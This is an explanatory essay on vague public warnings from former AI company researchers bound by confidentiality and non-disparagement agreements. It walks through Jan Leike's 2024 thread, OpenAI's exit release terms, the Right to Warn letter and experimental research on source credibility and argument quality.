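# How persuasive are vague warnings from AI company insiders who are bound to silence?

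## What are people who leave AI companies barred from saying, and what do they say instead?

Researchers who leave AI companies sometimes say publicly that their former employer is acting dangerously, but many of them give few facts that an outsider could check. Some have signed contracts that forbid them to say more. Others hold back out of caution or tact, and the audience often cannot tell which reason applies. A *vague warning* is a public statement that something is seriously wrong, made without *specifics*, meaning named events, dates, figures, documents or decisions that someone else could confirm or refute. Without specifics, listeners have to rely mostly on how expert and honest the speaker seems.

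One of the best-known cases is a thread that Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, posted on X on 17 May 2024, the day after his last day at the company. He and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had led the Superalignment team, which worked on ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever had announced his own departure a couple of days earlier in much warmer terms, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike's first announcement had said only "I resigned."

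### The thread, line by line

Leike's thread, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) reprinted in *OpenAI: Exodus*, begins with statements that are easy to check and accuse nobody. He gives his job titles, lists his team's published research and praises his colleagues. He says he joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to do this work.

Then Leike says he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership about "core priorities for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. This is a claim about events, which people who were in the meetings could confirm. But he gives no date and identifies no specific decision or person. The thread never mentions Sam Altman, the chief executive, an omission Mowshowitz found conspicuous.

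Next he says that OpenAI should spend "much more of our bandwidth" on preparing for the next generations of models, and he lists eight areas, from security and monitoring to societal impact. The list shows where he thinks the company is doing too little, but he doesn't say how much it is doing or how much would be enough. He adds that he is "concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there", but gives no facts to support this judgement.

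The complaint about computing power is firmer because it can be partly checked. Leike writes that over the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". He gives no figure, and "struggling" is too vague to test. But his complaint can be measured against a promise OpenAI made when it announced the team in 2023, to give it 20 percent of the computing power the company then had, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities*. Other members of the team knew whether their requests for machines went through, and OpenAI presumably has the records. Reporters soon began checking the claim.

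Leike then writes, in the sentence that made headlines, that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny ...". This is also a verdict, and he names no product, skipped safety process or premature launch. Mowshowitz presumed that the products included GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had released that week. The remaining lines are either general statements, such as that building machines smarter than humans is "an inherently dangerous endeavor", or exhortations, ending with an appeal to OpenAI's staff to change the culture.

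In the critical part of the thread, he makes several judgments, mentions a dispute without giving details, and makes one complaint that outsiders could partly check. He gives specifics only about his own job and his team's achievements.

### Three levels of content

It helps to have a scale for this. Suppose someone resigns from an invented company, Northlake, and might say any of the following:

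- **Verdict:** "Northlake does not take safety seriously."
- **Type of failure:** "Northlake releases models before it has finished testing them for dangerous uses."
- **Checkable particular:** "Northlake released its Heron model on 3 March, nine days into a six-week test of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The head of testing had objected in writing on 1 March."

Two people could agree on every fact about Northlake and still disagree about the verdict, so nothing Northlake publishes will settle it. Naming the type of failure gives a journalist or regulator somewhere to look, though Northlake can deny it in equally general terms. Giving a checkable detail puts the speaker at risk, because if the test ran its full six weeks, Northlake can produce the dates and discredit the speaker.

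Some statements span more than one level. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he gives a verdict when he says he resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human jobs). He also describes a type of failure, saying that the company did not prioritise its internal security. His most specific claim is that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This comes close to a checkable particular because it includes the asset, the kind of weakness and roughly how many people could have exploited it, but it gives no date or account of how the theft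 would have worked.

### What each constraint blocks

A *confidentiality agreement* is a contract that forbids revealing a company's non-public information, which includes far more than trade secrets. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders uses "trade secrets" only for information about how systems work that would let a rival copy them. "Confidential information" can mean anything non-public, including internal discussions and safety systems that give no competitive edge. He imagines a company whose staff say openly among themselves that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee could not repeat that outside the company, even though it reveals nothing about the technology.

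Such an agreement bars the person leaving Northlake from sharing any checkable detail, such as the length of the test, the day it started or the written objection. They can still give their verdict, because a low opinion of a company is not company information. It is unclear whether they can name the type of failure. Doing so is criticism, but it also summarises what they saw from the inside, and a cautious lawyer might well strike it out.

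This is why thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind could complain, in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". They could say that they were worried, but could not give the reasons a stranger would need to give their worry any weight.

A *non-disparagement clause* forbids criticising the company, even with facts that are true or public. It blocks all three statements about Northlake, and would do so even if Northlake had published the test dates itself. OpenAI's exit agreement contained one. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who reported on the agreement, pointed out that a former employee might break it by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public research paper was low-quality.

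The two kinds of contract also distort what the public hears in different ways. A confidentiality agreement blocks good news as well as bad, so an insider cannot describe an unannounced safety success, while a non-disparagement clause blocks only the bad. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, the AI safety writer Rob Bensinger wants companies that are building AGI to guard their technical secrets very tightly, but regards a permanent ban on negative statements, with positive ones still allowed, as deception.

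It is debatable how much the non-disparagement clause adds in practice. Beth Barnes, who had signed OpenAI's agreement and later headed research at the evaluation group METR, commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post that tried to identify which former employees were still under the clause. She argued that confidentiality already covers any criticism based on what a person saw inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. If she is right, even the bare verdict on Northlake is risky. Not everyone has been that strict. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the exit agreement but remained under a confidentiality agreement, said openly that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He was free to give that verdict, though his contract still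 barred him from sharing the internal details.

Some agreements also forbid the signer to reveal that they exist. A *gag clause* is any term that stops a former employee from criticising the company or from revealing that such a term exists. The second kind of restriction prevents the signer from explaining why a warning is vague. The person leaving Northlake cannot say "I signed something, so I can't tell you more", and the audience may conclude that there is no more to tell. This secrecy can outlast the ban on criticism. One former OpenAI employee commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the company had released him from non-disparagement by email, and that he then noticed he still could not acknowledge that the agreement had ever existed. He wrote back to ask for permission.

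Financial pressure restricts speech less precisely than a contract does. OpenAI made departing employees' *vested equity*, the shares or share-like units they had already earned, depend on signing its agreement. Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Mowshowitz puts the amount at 85 percent of the Kokotajlo family's net worth. A person in that position has to guess what might annoy the company, and may hold back statements that no contract covers. Fear of a lawsuit can have the same effect. OpenAI's agreement made signers liable for unlimited damages if they breached it. Barnes had legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable, and she thought that suing someone over reasonable safety criticism would be against OpenAI's own interests. But even winning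 in court is expensive, and someone who isn't sure whether they may say that a company "releases models before it has finished testing them" can avoid the question by giving only their overall judgment, or by saying nothing. Whistleblower law offers little help because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and the letter's signatories feared risks that no law yet regulated.

Barnes said that financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She wanted a reputation for keeping agreements, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. She thought that many researchers also wanted to remain neutral experts, and that companies could retaliate informally, such as by making life harder for a critic's colleagues and collaborators. Loyalty to colleagues especially keeps people from giving names or describing specific episodes. The person leaving Northlake might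 be willing to denounce the company but still leave out the written objection, because everyone inside would know who wrote it.

Insiders may also withhold details for fear of spreading dangerous information. If Heron did give useful help with a biological weapon, the most convincing evidence would be the questions it answered, and a responsible person would not publish those, or the details of an open security hole. This restraint needs no contract, and the letter's signatories accepted a version of it when they asked for freedom to raise concerns but agreed that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. It blocks much less than people sometimes suppose, because facts such as the release date and the nine days of testing would not help anyone build a weapon.

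### Had Leike signed?

Nobody has publicly established whether a non-disparagement clause applied to Leike when he posted. He very probably had a confidentiality agreement, since these are normal in the industry, which would explain why he gave no figures on computing power. After he and Sutskever resigned but before he posted his thread, a commentator quoted by Mowshowitz thought it "likely (though not certain)" that both had signed non-disparagement agreements. Mowshowitz presumed that OpenAI would not go after Leike or his equity over such a restrained statement. The notes to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* name several former employees who were not subject to the agreement, but not Leike. In a comment under the same post, Piper says that Sutskever's non-disparagement agreement was mutual.

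OpenAI's paperwork gave departing staff sixty days to sign, and Leike posted his thread one day after leaving, so he may not have signed anything yet. Or he may have signed and decided that OpenAI would not dare to enforce the agreement. He was not relying on the general release from non-disparagement that OpenAI later sent to former staff, since *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), Mowshowitz's follow-up, shows that it came after the thread.

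Judging by the thread's wording, at least some of the vagueness was probably Leike's choice. Someone strictly obeying a non-disparagement clause would not have written the sentence about shiny products. A confidentiality agreement would cover most of what the thread leaves out, but he might also have left it out because he loved his team, as he says he did, and hoped that the colleagues he left behind could still change the company. Trade secrets don't easily explain why he never mentions Altman.

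### Whether such warnings persuade, and whether they should

Vague warnings of this kind continued after OpenAI dropped its clauses. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). It is unclear whether any agreement limited what he could say.

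The figure of a hundred million readers doesn't show how many of them changed their minds. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) predicted that the open letter of June 2024 would work as a Rorschach test, in which believers in AI risk would see confirmation and sceptics would see one more alarm without evidence. Psychology experiments can help to show whether people really respond this way to an expert who gives no reasons.

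A warning may persuade people more or less than it logically should. When Leike and Sutskever left, a sceptic quoted by Mowshowitz argued that people who truly expected catastrophe would break their agreements rather than resign and post cryptic messages. Mowshowitz accepted this argument for an imminent disaster but not for a company that was slowly becoming careless, where an insider never has an obvious day to give up everything and speak.

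## How did the gag clauses come to light, and what did they say?

The public learned about OpenAI's exit agreement because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign it. After leaving in April 2024, he wrote in public comments that he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company later. He wasn't sure yet what he would want to say, and he was a bit scared of media attention.

Not all readers immediately saw how odd this was. His equity had already vested, but one reader suggested that he was probably describing unvested equity, which anyone loses by quitting.

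### The reports and the apology

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported on 17 May, the day of Leike's thread, that she had seen OpenAI's exit agreement. People had spent the week guessing why Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and no former employee would help them. The agreement offered an explanation for this silence, because it barred leavers from criticising OpenAI for life and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed, with their vested equity at stake.

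OpenAI did not answer Piper's questions before publication. Afterwards, a spokesperson sent her a statement that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day Altman apologised on X. He confirmed that the old exit papers had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation", said that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said his team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him. To accept this offer, former employees who feared retaliation from OpenAI would have had to approach its chief executive.

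On 22 May Vox published a second report by Piper, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. The report reproduced the key documents, including what departing employees had to sign.

### How the agreement worked

The terms for leaving OpenAI were set long before anyone resigned. Staff held units through holding companies, including Aestas, LLC, rather than ordinary shares. Under section 7.5(c) of the company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a person who left had sixty days to sign a general release of claims, or the company would cancel all their units.

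A general release is a promise not to sue over anything that has happened so far. Employers often ask for one, usually in return for severance pay. Section 7.5(c) doesn't mention criticism, and an employee who read it on joining would have had little reason to expect to be asked to promise silence. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could decide, within a few limits, what else went into it.

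When the employee resigned, they received a letter repeating the sixty-day condition, along with the General Release that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing employees. The release begins with what the employee gets for signing, which is to "retain all equity Units" that have already vested. Contract lawyers call this consideration, the thing of value that each side gives the other. Piper wrote that this line was the first of three moments in her reporting that made her say "whoa", because OpenAI was offering people what they had already earned.

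In exchange the employee gives up every legal claim they can lawfully give up, including claims for discrimination, wrongful dismissal and whistleblowing. That release is thorough but ordinary. Paragraph 14 is unusual because in it the employee agrees not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party. The ban covers statements about OpenAI and its officers, directors, employees, investors and affiliates, and it has no end date, which is why Piper describes it as lifelong. Since the clause lists "disparaging" separately from "defamatory", a signer could break the promise by saying something true.

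The ban applies only to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", which narrows it a little. A signer could argue that a measured warning about safety had a different purpose, but nobody knows whether an arbitrator would have agreed, and the signer would have risked losing their equity. In the same paragraph, the signer promises not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and prospective employees. Advising a friend to turn down a job at OpenAI might have broken that promise.

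Paragraph 10 requires the employee to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". The employee may tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant, a spouse or partner, their parents and their children, but not siblings or friends, and is liable if anyone they tell passes the terms on. Read strictly, the paragraph protects the agreement's terms but not its existence, so Piper's summary goes slightly further than the wording. This distinction would not have helped a signer much, because saying "I have promised not to criticise OpenAI" discloses a term.

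The release also restates, in very broad language, the duty of confidentiality that departing employees had accepted when they joined. Its definition of proprietary information includes trade secrets and computer programs, but also "policies", "staffing", "practices" and "philosophies". This wording seems to strongly support Beth Barnes's argument that confidentiality already covers any criticism drawn from inside knowledge, because it's hard to think of an observation about a company's safety work that doesn't concern a policy or a practice.

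If a signer broke these promises, OpenAI could recover the equity, damages and legal costs. Except for requests for an injunction, disputes went to a private arbitrator in San Francisco rather than a judge or jury, and the loser paid the winner's lawyers.

The equity agreement gave employees sixty days to sign the release, but the release became void unless they signed within seven. Vox saw emails in which OpenAI held people to the seven-day deadline. One former employee asked for another week to review the documents, and a representative answered that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". OpenAI seems to have given extensions to people who insisted, but most did not. Those who signed also declared, in paragraph 9, that they were acting without "any duress or undue influence" and either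 had their own lawyer or had chosen not to have one.

Vox reported that after one man refused the first version and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped warning him that it could cancel his units and instead told him he would not be eligible for future tender offers. A tender offer is an occasional sale that a private company organises so that staff can turn their equity into cash, since its shares don't trade on a stock market. Section 7.9 of the Aestas agreement let the company's manager decide who could take part. Someone who is excluded may hold units worth millions on paper but be unable to sell them, possibly for many years.

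The company also had a power that didn't depend on the release. If it decided in good faith that a former employee's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, it could force them out and reduce their units to zero. No former employee is known to have lost units this way. But a promise to give up another method of retaliation left this power in the contract, and it applied even to people who had signed nothing or whom OpenAI had released from everything. The former employees Piper spoke to were nervous for this reason.

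Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". The OpenAI representative who wrote to the second employee had described the company as "just doing things by the book".

### What OpenAI conceded and what it disputed

OpenAI never denied that the terms existed, but it said that no one had lost equity because of them, and its leaders said they had not known about the threat.

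No published case contradicts OpenAI's first denial, that it never took anyone's equity. The denial would cover even Kokotajlo, since OpenAI said that its promise applied to people who had not signed. But it is weak evidence that the clause did no harm, because a threat can work without being carried out, and according to Vox most former employees gave in. OpenAI could also have barred someone from tender offers without making the denial false. When Vox asked about that tactic, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which doesn't settle whether their ability to sell depended on what they had signed.

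The second denial is harder to assess. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. Yet Kwon had signed the exit letter as general counsel, and its first page stated the equity condition in plain language. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the releases, and papers from as late as 29 April 2024 still contained the same terms. Altman signed the last page of the Aestas agreement three times.

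Altman was responsible for the clause about cancelling units, but his signature doesn't prove that he had read it. The clause is on page 51 of a dense agreement, and chief executives sign many long documents that their lawyers have drafted. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know about the clause, which is a stronger conclusion than they support. Kwon has less of an excuse, because the letter was short and he was the company's top lawyer. Vox asked OpenAI whether Altman's statement contradicted his signature, and got no answer. The day the documents appeared, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

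On 23 May OpenAI sent a memo to its former employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the memo's central promise, that the company "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the recipient had signed. OpenAI also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms or the terms against recruiting its staff. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and apologised again, this time for changing the language so late.

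This went much further than Altman's first post, and Piper called it a huge step forward. But the confidentiality agreements stayed in force, and OpenAI made no commitment about tender offers, though Piper had argued that it should. A memo about what a company will not enforce is also less secure than a new contract, because the company can later reverse it.

OpenAI also made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other, and Bloomberg reported that the release covered "a majority" of former staff. If Sutskever's agreement was mutual, as Piper says, the general release did not free him, and his public silence about the company after May 2024 could be contractual, though it could equally be his own choice.

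### The Right to Warn letter

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024, twelve days after the memo. Of its thirteen signatories, eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who was still there and had earlier worked at Anthropic. Six people signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Nanda was the only current employee of these companies to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all eminent AI scientists, endorsed the letter.

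The signatories argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how large the risks are. They wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share any of this with governments, and none to share it with the public. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but their confidentiality agreements let them complain only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

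They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreement may forbid criticism about risks, and the company may not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Current and former staff get a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company supports open criticism, including in public, provided that staff protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
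4. The company does not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first principle in its memo. That principle would have allowed the person leaving the invented company Northlake to say that the company does not take safety seriously. They would have needed the fourth principle to disclose the release date and the nine days of testing. Under the fourth, the signatories accepted that staff should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed, and claimed the freedom to go straight to the public only until then. They did not specify who decides whether a process is inadequate or has failed. A company and its critic would often disagree about this, and under an ordinary confidentiality agreement the critic carries the risk of being wrong.

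Saunders, one of the signatories, traced the principles to OpenAI's firing of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and to the agreements the company made staff sign, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024).

The letter contains no incident, date or decision that an outsider could check, and it singles out no company. Kokotajlo went a little further in the press, telling the New York Times that OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing to be the first there", a remark that Platformer quoted. His judgment is harsher than Leike's, but it also gives outsiders nothing specific to check.

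### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the dispute moved from what former employees could tell the public to what they could tell the government. Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and on 1 July they wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, asking for an investigation. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from contacting its staff about a possible violation of securities law.

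The main allegations were that OpenAI's agreements "prohibited and discouraged" staff from reporting violations to regulators, made them waive whistleblower rewards, and required them to tell the company about their communications with the government (Nicodemus, 2024).

The leaked release matches only part of this account. Signers could still file charges with any state or federal agency and give it information, but they waived any money they might recover as a result. The waiver refers to recovery "from OpenAI", while the SEC pays its rewards from a government fund, so the company could have argued that the waiver did not cover those rewards. An employee with seven days and no lawyer would probably not have noticed the distinction. Paragraph 14 requires signers to tell OpenAI about an order from a court or agency, which is narrower than having to report every conversation with a regulator.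 However, the whistleblowers attached several agreements to their complaint, and the worst wording may be in ones that have not leaked.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long record of supporting whistleblowers, wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of the new versions. He also asked how many employees had sought the company's permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, whether OpenAI had granted it, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. He set a deadline of 15 August.

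The SEC would not tell Business Insider whether it had received a complaint. No SEC action against OpenAI over these agreements appears to have become public by late 2026. The lack of public action is weak evidence about the merits, since the SEC can look into a matter and drop it without announcing it.

The legal theory has since led to a settlement with another company, the shoe retailer Foot Locker. The SEC brought the settled case under the same rule on 22 May 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). Foot Locker's separation agreements had let former staff take part in SEC investigations but barred them from receiving whistleblower awards. OpenAI's release had much the same structure, although Foot Locker's waiver was more explicit.

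### Anthropic, and exit terms since 2024

Around the start of July 2024, the public learned that OpenAI was not the only AI company with hidden non-disparagement terms. The disclosure began as something close to a vague warning. A critic wrote in an online post that he was confident, based on private information he couldn't share, that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to promise never to disparage the company and never to reveal the promise. He knew of no threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

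This time the company confirmed the substance within days. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, replied that it had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them since 1 June, and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. He added that signers were free to say they had signed, and that he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Nanda, the Right to Warn signatory, answered that his own agreement had been clear and had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms, and that Anthropic had only recently released him.

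In June, Nanda signed a public letter against such agreements. He had already accepted one from a company the letter did not name, and few readers could have known that.

People leaving Anthropic could turn down severance, which was extra money, and be no worse off than before, whereas those leaving OpenAI stood to lose what they already had. But both arrangements hid the restriction from the audience, so a listener in early 2024 who heard no complaints from either company's former staff did not know that an agreement might be keeping them quiet.

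In October 2024 Anthropic added a commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules. It promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, and not to stop anyone from disclosing such a clause. If that commitment still held when Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, a non-disparagement clause should not have prevented him from explaining his warning, although confidentiality obligations still could have.

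Outsiders know much less about what people leaving AI companies sign now. No exit papers from 2025 or 2026 comparable to the 2024 leak seem to have become public, whether from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Outsiders have only a few company promises as evidence, and OpenAI's covered only its standard paperwork, so a senior person who negotiates an individual settlement can still accept a mutual non-disparagement clause.

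## Can a trusted speaker persuade people without giving reasons?

Experiments suggest that when people have little at stake, a credible speaker can often persuade them without good reasons, because they don't examine the reasons closely. People with more at stake are more careful, and a good reputation rarely makes up for reasons they can see are bad. But if the reasons are unclear, trust in the speaker affects even careful people's judgement.

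The experiments vary *source credibility*, which is how expert and honest the audience thinks a speaker is, and *argument quality*, which is how strong the reasons and evidence in a message are, whoever delivers it. A vague warning from someone like Jan Leike combines high credibility, at least among people who know his work, with very little argument.

The answer also depends on what researchers count as persuasion. A listener can believe a warning without worrying much, or worry without acting. Most laboratory studies measure belief or general approval, but people who warn the public usually want action.

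### Credentials and reasons

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman played recordings to 145 students at the University of Missouri. Every recording argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. The participants thought they were helping to rate the recordings for broadcast quality.

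The researchers told half the students that the university might bring in the exam the following year, so they might have to sit it themselves, and told the rest that any change was ten years off. They also varied the supposed author, which was either a national commission led by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. Some students heard eight strong arguments, backed by statistics and other data, while others heard eight weak ones that relied on quotations, opinions and anecdotes. One weak argument was that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

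The table gives the average attitude to the exam in each group, in standard deviations. Higher numbers mean more support.

| | Expert author | Non-expert author |
|---|---|---|
| Exam next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Exam next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Exam in ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Students who might have to sit the exam responded to the arguments, and it made little difference to them who had written them. The author mattered more to students the exam would not affect. Weak arguments from the commission persuaded them at least as well as strong arguments from the schoolchildren.

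Among the low-stakes students, an expert with weak arguments persuaded better than a non-expert with weak arguments, but it is less certain that the expert persuaded better than silence. The result therefore offers limited encouragement to an insider who can give only a verdict. The researchers also surveyed eighteen students who had heard no recording, and their average was −0.18. The low-stakes students who heard weak arguments from the commission scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about eighteen students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

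*Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, found the same general pattern with magazine advertisements, using sports celebrities in place of the commission. Chaiken (1980) came a little closer to the insider's situation by varying how many arguments people received. Those with little at stake changed their opinions more after one argument from a likable speaker than after five from an unlikable one. Among those with more at stake, there was a slight difference in the opposite direction.

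Most people who come across a resignation thread on X are probably like the students in the Missouri experiment who were less attentive because their exam was ten years away. Many listeners presumably think that an AI catastrophe is at least that far off. A researcher with a job offer from OpenAI, or a senator drafting a bill, has more reason to ask what the evidence is. It's hard to say who has a stake in AI risk, though, since a warning of global catastrophe concerns everyone if it is true. Johnson and Eagly, who reviewed the research on involvement, argue that psychologists have used the term to mean different things, and someone can care deeply about AI on principle without expecting it to affect them.

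A smaller result from the same experiment is bad news for people who can't give details. The strength of the arguments affected how qualified the author seemed more than the author's credentials did. The students rated how qualified the author was to speak on the subject, from 1 to 11. The average was 6.8 among those who thought the author was the commission and 5.7 among those who thought it was the high school class. It was 7.6 among those who heard strong arguments and 4.9 among those who heard weak ones.

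*On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* offers the explanation that listeners may first judge from the quality of the arguments whether the speaker is an expert, and then trust the speaker if he or she seems to be one. In a later experiment that the paper describes, perceived expertise accounted for part of the effect of argument quality on people's attitudes.

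If this is right, source credibility and argument quality are not independent, and an insider can't simply make up for a lack of one with more of the other. AI researchers already knew Leike's record, so they didn't need the thread to judge him competent. Strangers had only his job title and what he wrote, and a contract that removes the specifics also removes much of what would have shown them that he knew his subject.

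### When careful readers can't tell

Weak arguments are a poor model of a vague warning. Anyone can see that a friend's good job is a bad reason to require an exam. But someone who reads that Leike's team was "struggling for compute" can't tell whether there is a good reason behind the complaint.

*Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (Chaiken and Maheswaran, 1994) tested messages that were ambiguous in this way. It built on the heuristic-systematic model, which grew out of the question of whether people ever change their minds without carefully examining the arguments (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015). The model distinguishes systematic processing, which is judging the content of a message, from heuristic processing, which is relying on a rule of thumb such as "experts are usually right".

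Students in the experiment read a description of a new telephone answering machine. Some believed it came from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products independently, and others believed it came from the sales staff of Kmart, a discount chain. The description's case for the machine was clearly strong, clearly weak, or ambiguous. The researchers also told some students that their opinions would have real influence on a decision about selling the machine, and led the rest to think the task mattered little.

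Students who thought the task unimportant relied on the source alone, whether the description was strong, weak or ambiguous. Students who thought it important paid attention to the content, and clear content could override the source's reputation.

Students who took the task seriously still thought about the content of the ambiguous description, but the source influenced what they thought. Those who believed the description came from the magazine had more favourable thoughts about the machine than those who believed the same words came from the shop, and these thoughts affected their final opinions. The source's credibility also had some direct effect on their opinions, as it did for the less attentive students.

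This experiment is the closest laboratory match to a vague warning, and it suggests that when a text is unclear, the speaker's reputation can sway even careful readers. Suppose two people study Leike's thread closely. One respects him and concludes that OpenAI broke its promise about computing power and left the team short. The other thinks safety researchers exaggerate and concludes that he is making the usual complaint of a team that wanted more machines. Each can point to a line that fits their conclusion. The experiment gives reason to expect what Platformer predicted, that the Right to Warn letter would work as a Rorschach test.

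The effect also works against speakers. If a company persuades people that a former employee is bitter or out of touch, careful readers may interpret the same sentences less charitably. Specifics, such as a dated document, would limit this because they leave less room for interpretation.

The experiment is far from a perfect match for an insider's vague warning. Even the ambiguous description included some information about the machine's features, whereas a bare verdict such as "Northlake does not take safety seriously" leaves readers almost nothing to interpret. Careful people may disregard a message that contains too little information. The students also had no reason to think that the source knew more than it was allowed to tell them, whereas many people suspected that OpenAI's former staff did.

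Mood may also matter. In a related experiment, researchers put students in a happy or sad mood and then gave them a message from a highly credible source. According to *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994), the sad students relied more on the source's credibility than the happy ones did when the arguments were ambiguous. Warnings about AI tend to be gloomy, so their tone might increase the speaker's influence. But sadness differs from fear, and nobody seems to have checked whether frightened readers behave the same way.

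### The price of leaving out support

Vagueness could help a speaker persuade people, because each extra claim gives opponents something to attack and because people may find reasons they work out for themselves more convincing than reasons they are given. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe takes both possibilities seriously in *Justification explicitness and persuasive effect*. He also gives the opposing argument that a speaker willing to set out their evidence may seem more honest and better informed.

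O'Keefe pooled the experiments that compared more and less explicit versions of the same message. His *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises the results:

- Stating the overall conclusion, instead of leaving the audience to infer it, made messages more persuasive (17 studies, a correlation of about 0.10).
- Stating the conclusion in more detail also helped (18 studies, about 0.10).
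- Naming the sources of information helped slightly (13 studies, about 0.07).
- Spelling out the supporting arguments helped most (18 studies, about 0.14).

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.14 corresponds roughly to 57 people in 100 agreeing after reading the full version and 43 in 100 after reading the reduced one. But the vaguer version was not more persuasive in any of the averages. Stating the conclusion seemed to help as much with listeners who initially disagreed as with those already on the speaker's side.

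Leike's thread stated its conclusion, so the figures on detail and support matter most for him. They may understate how much persuasiveness he lost by leaving details out. One of the studies O'Keefe included compared advertisements that stated the principle linking evidence to claim with ones that left it out, and ordinary readers can usually supply that step themselves. But nobody outside OpenAI could work out how many requests for computing power the company had refused.

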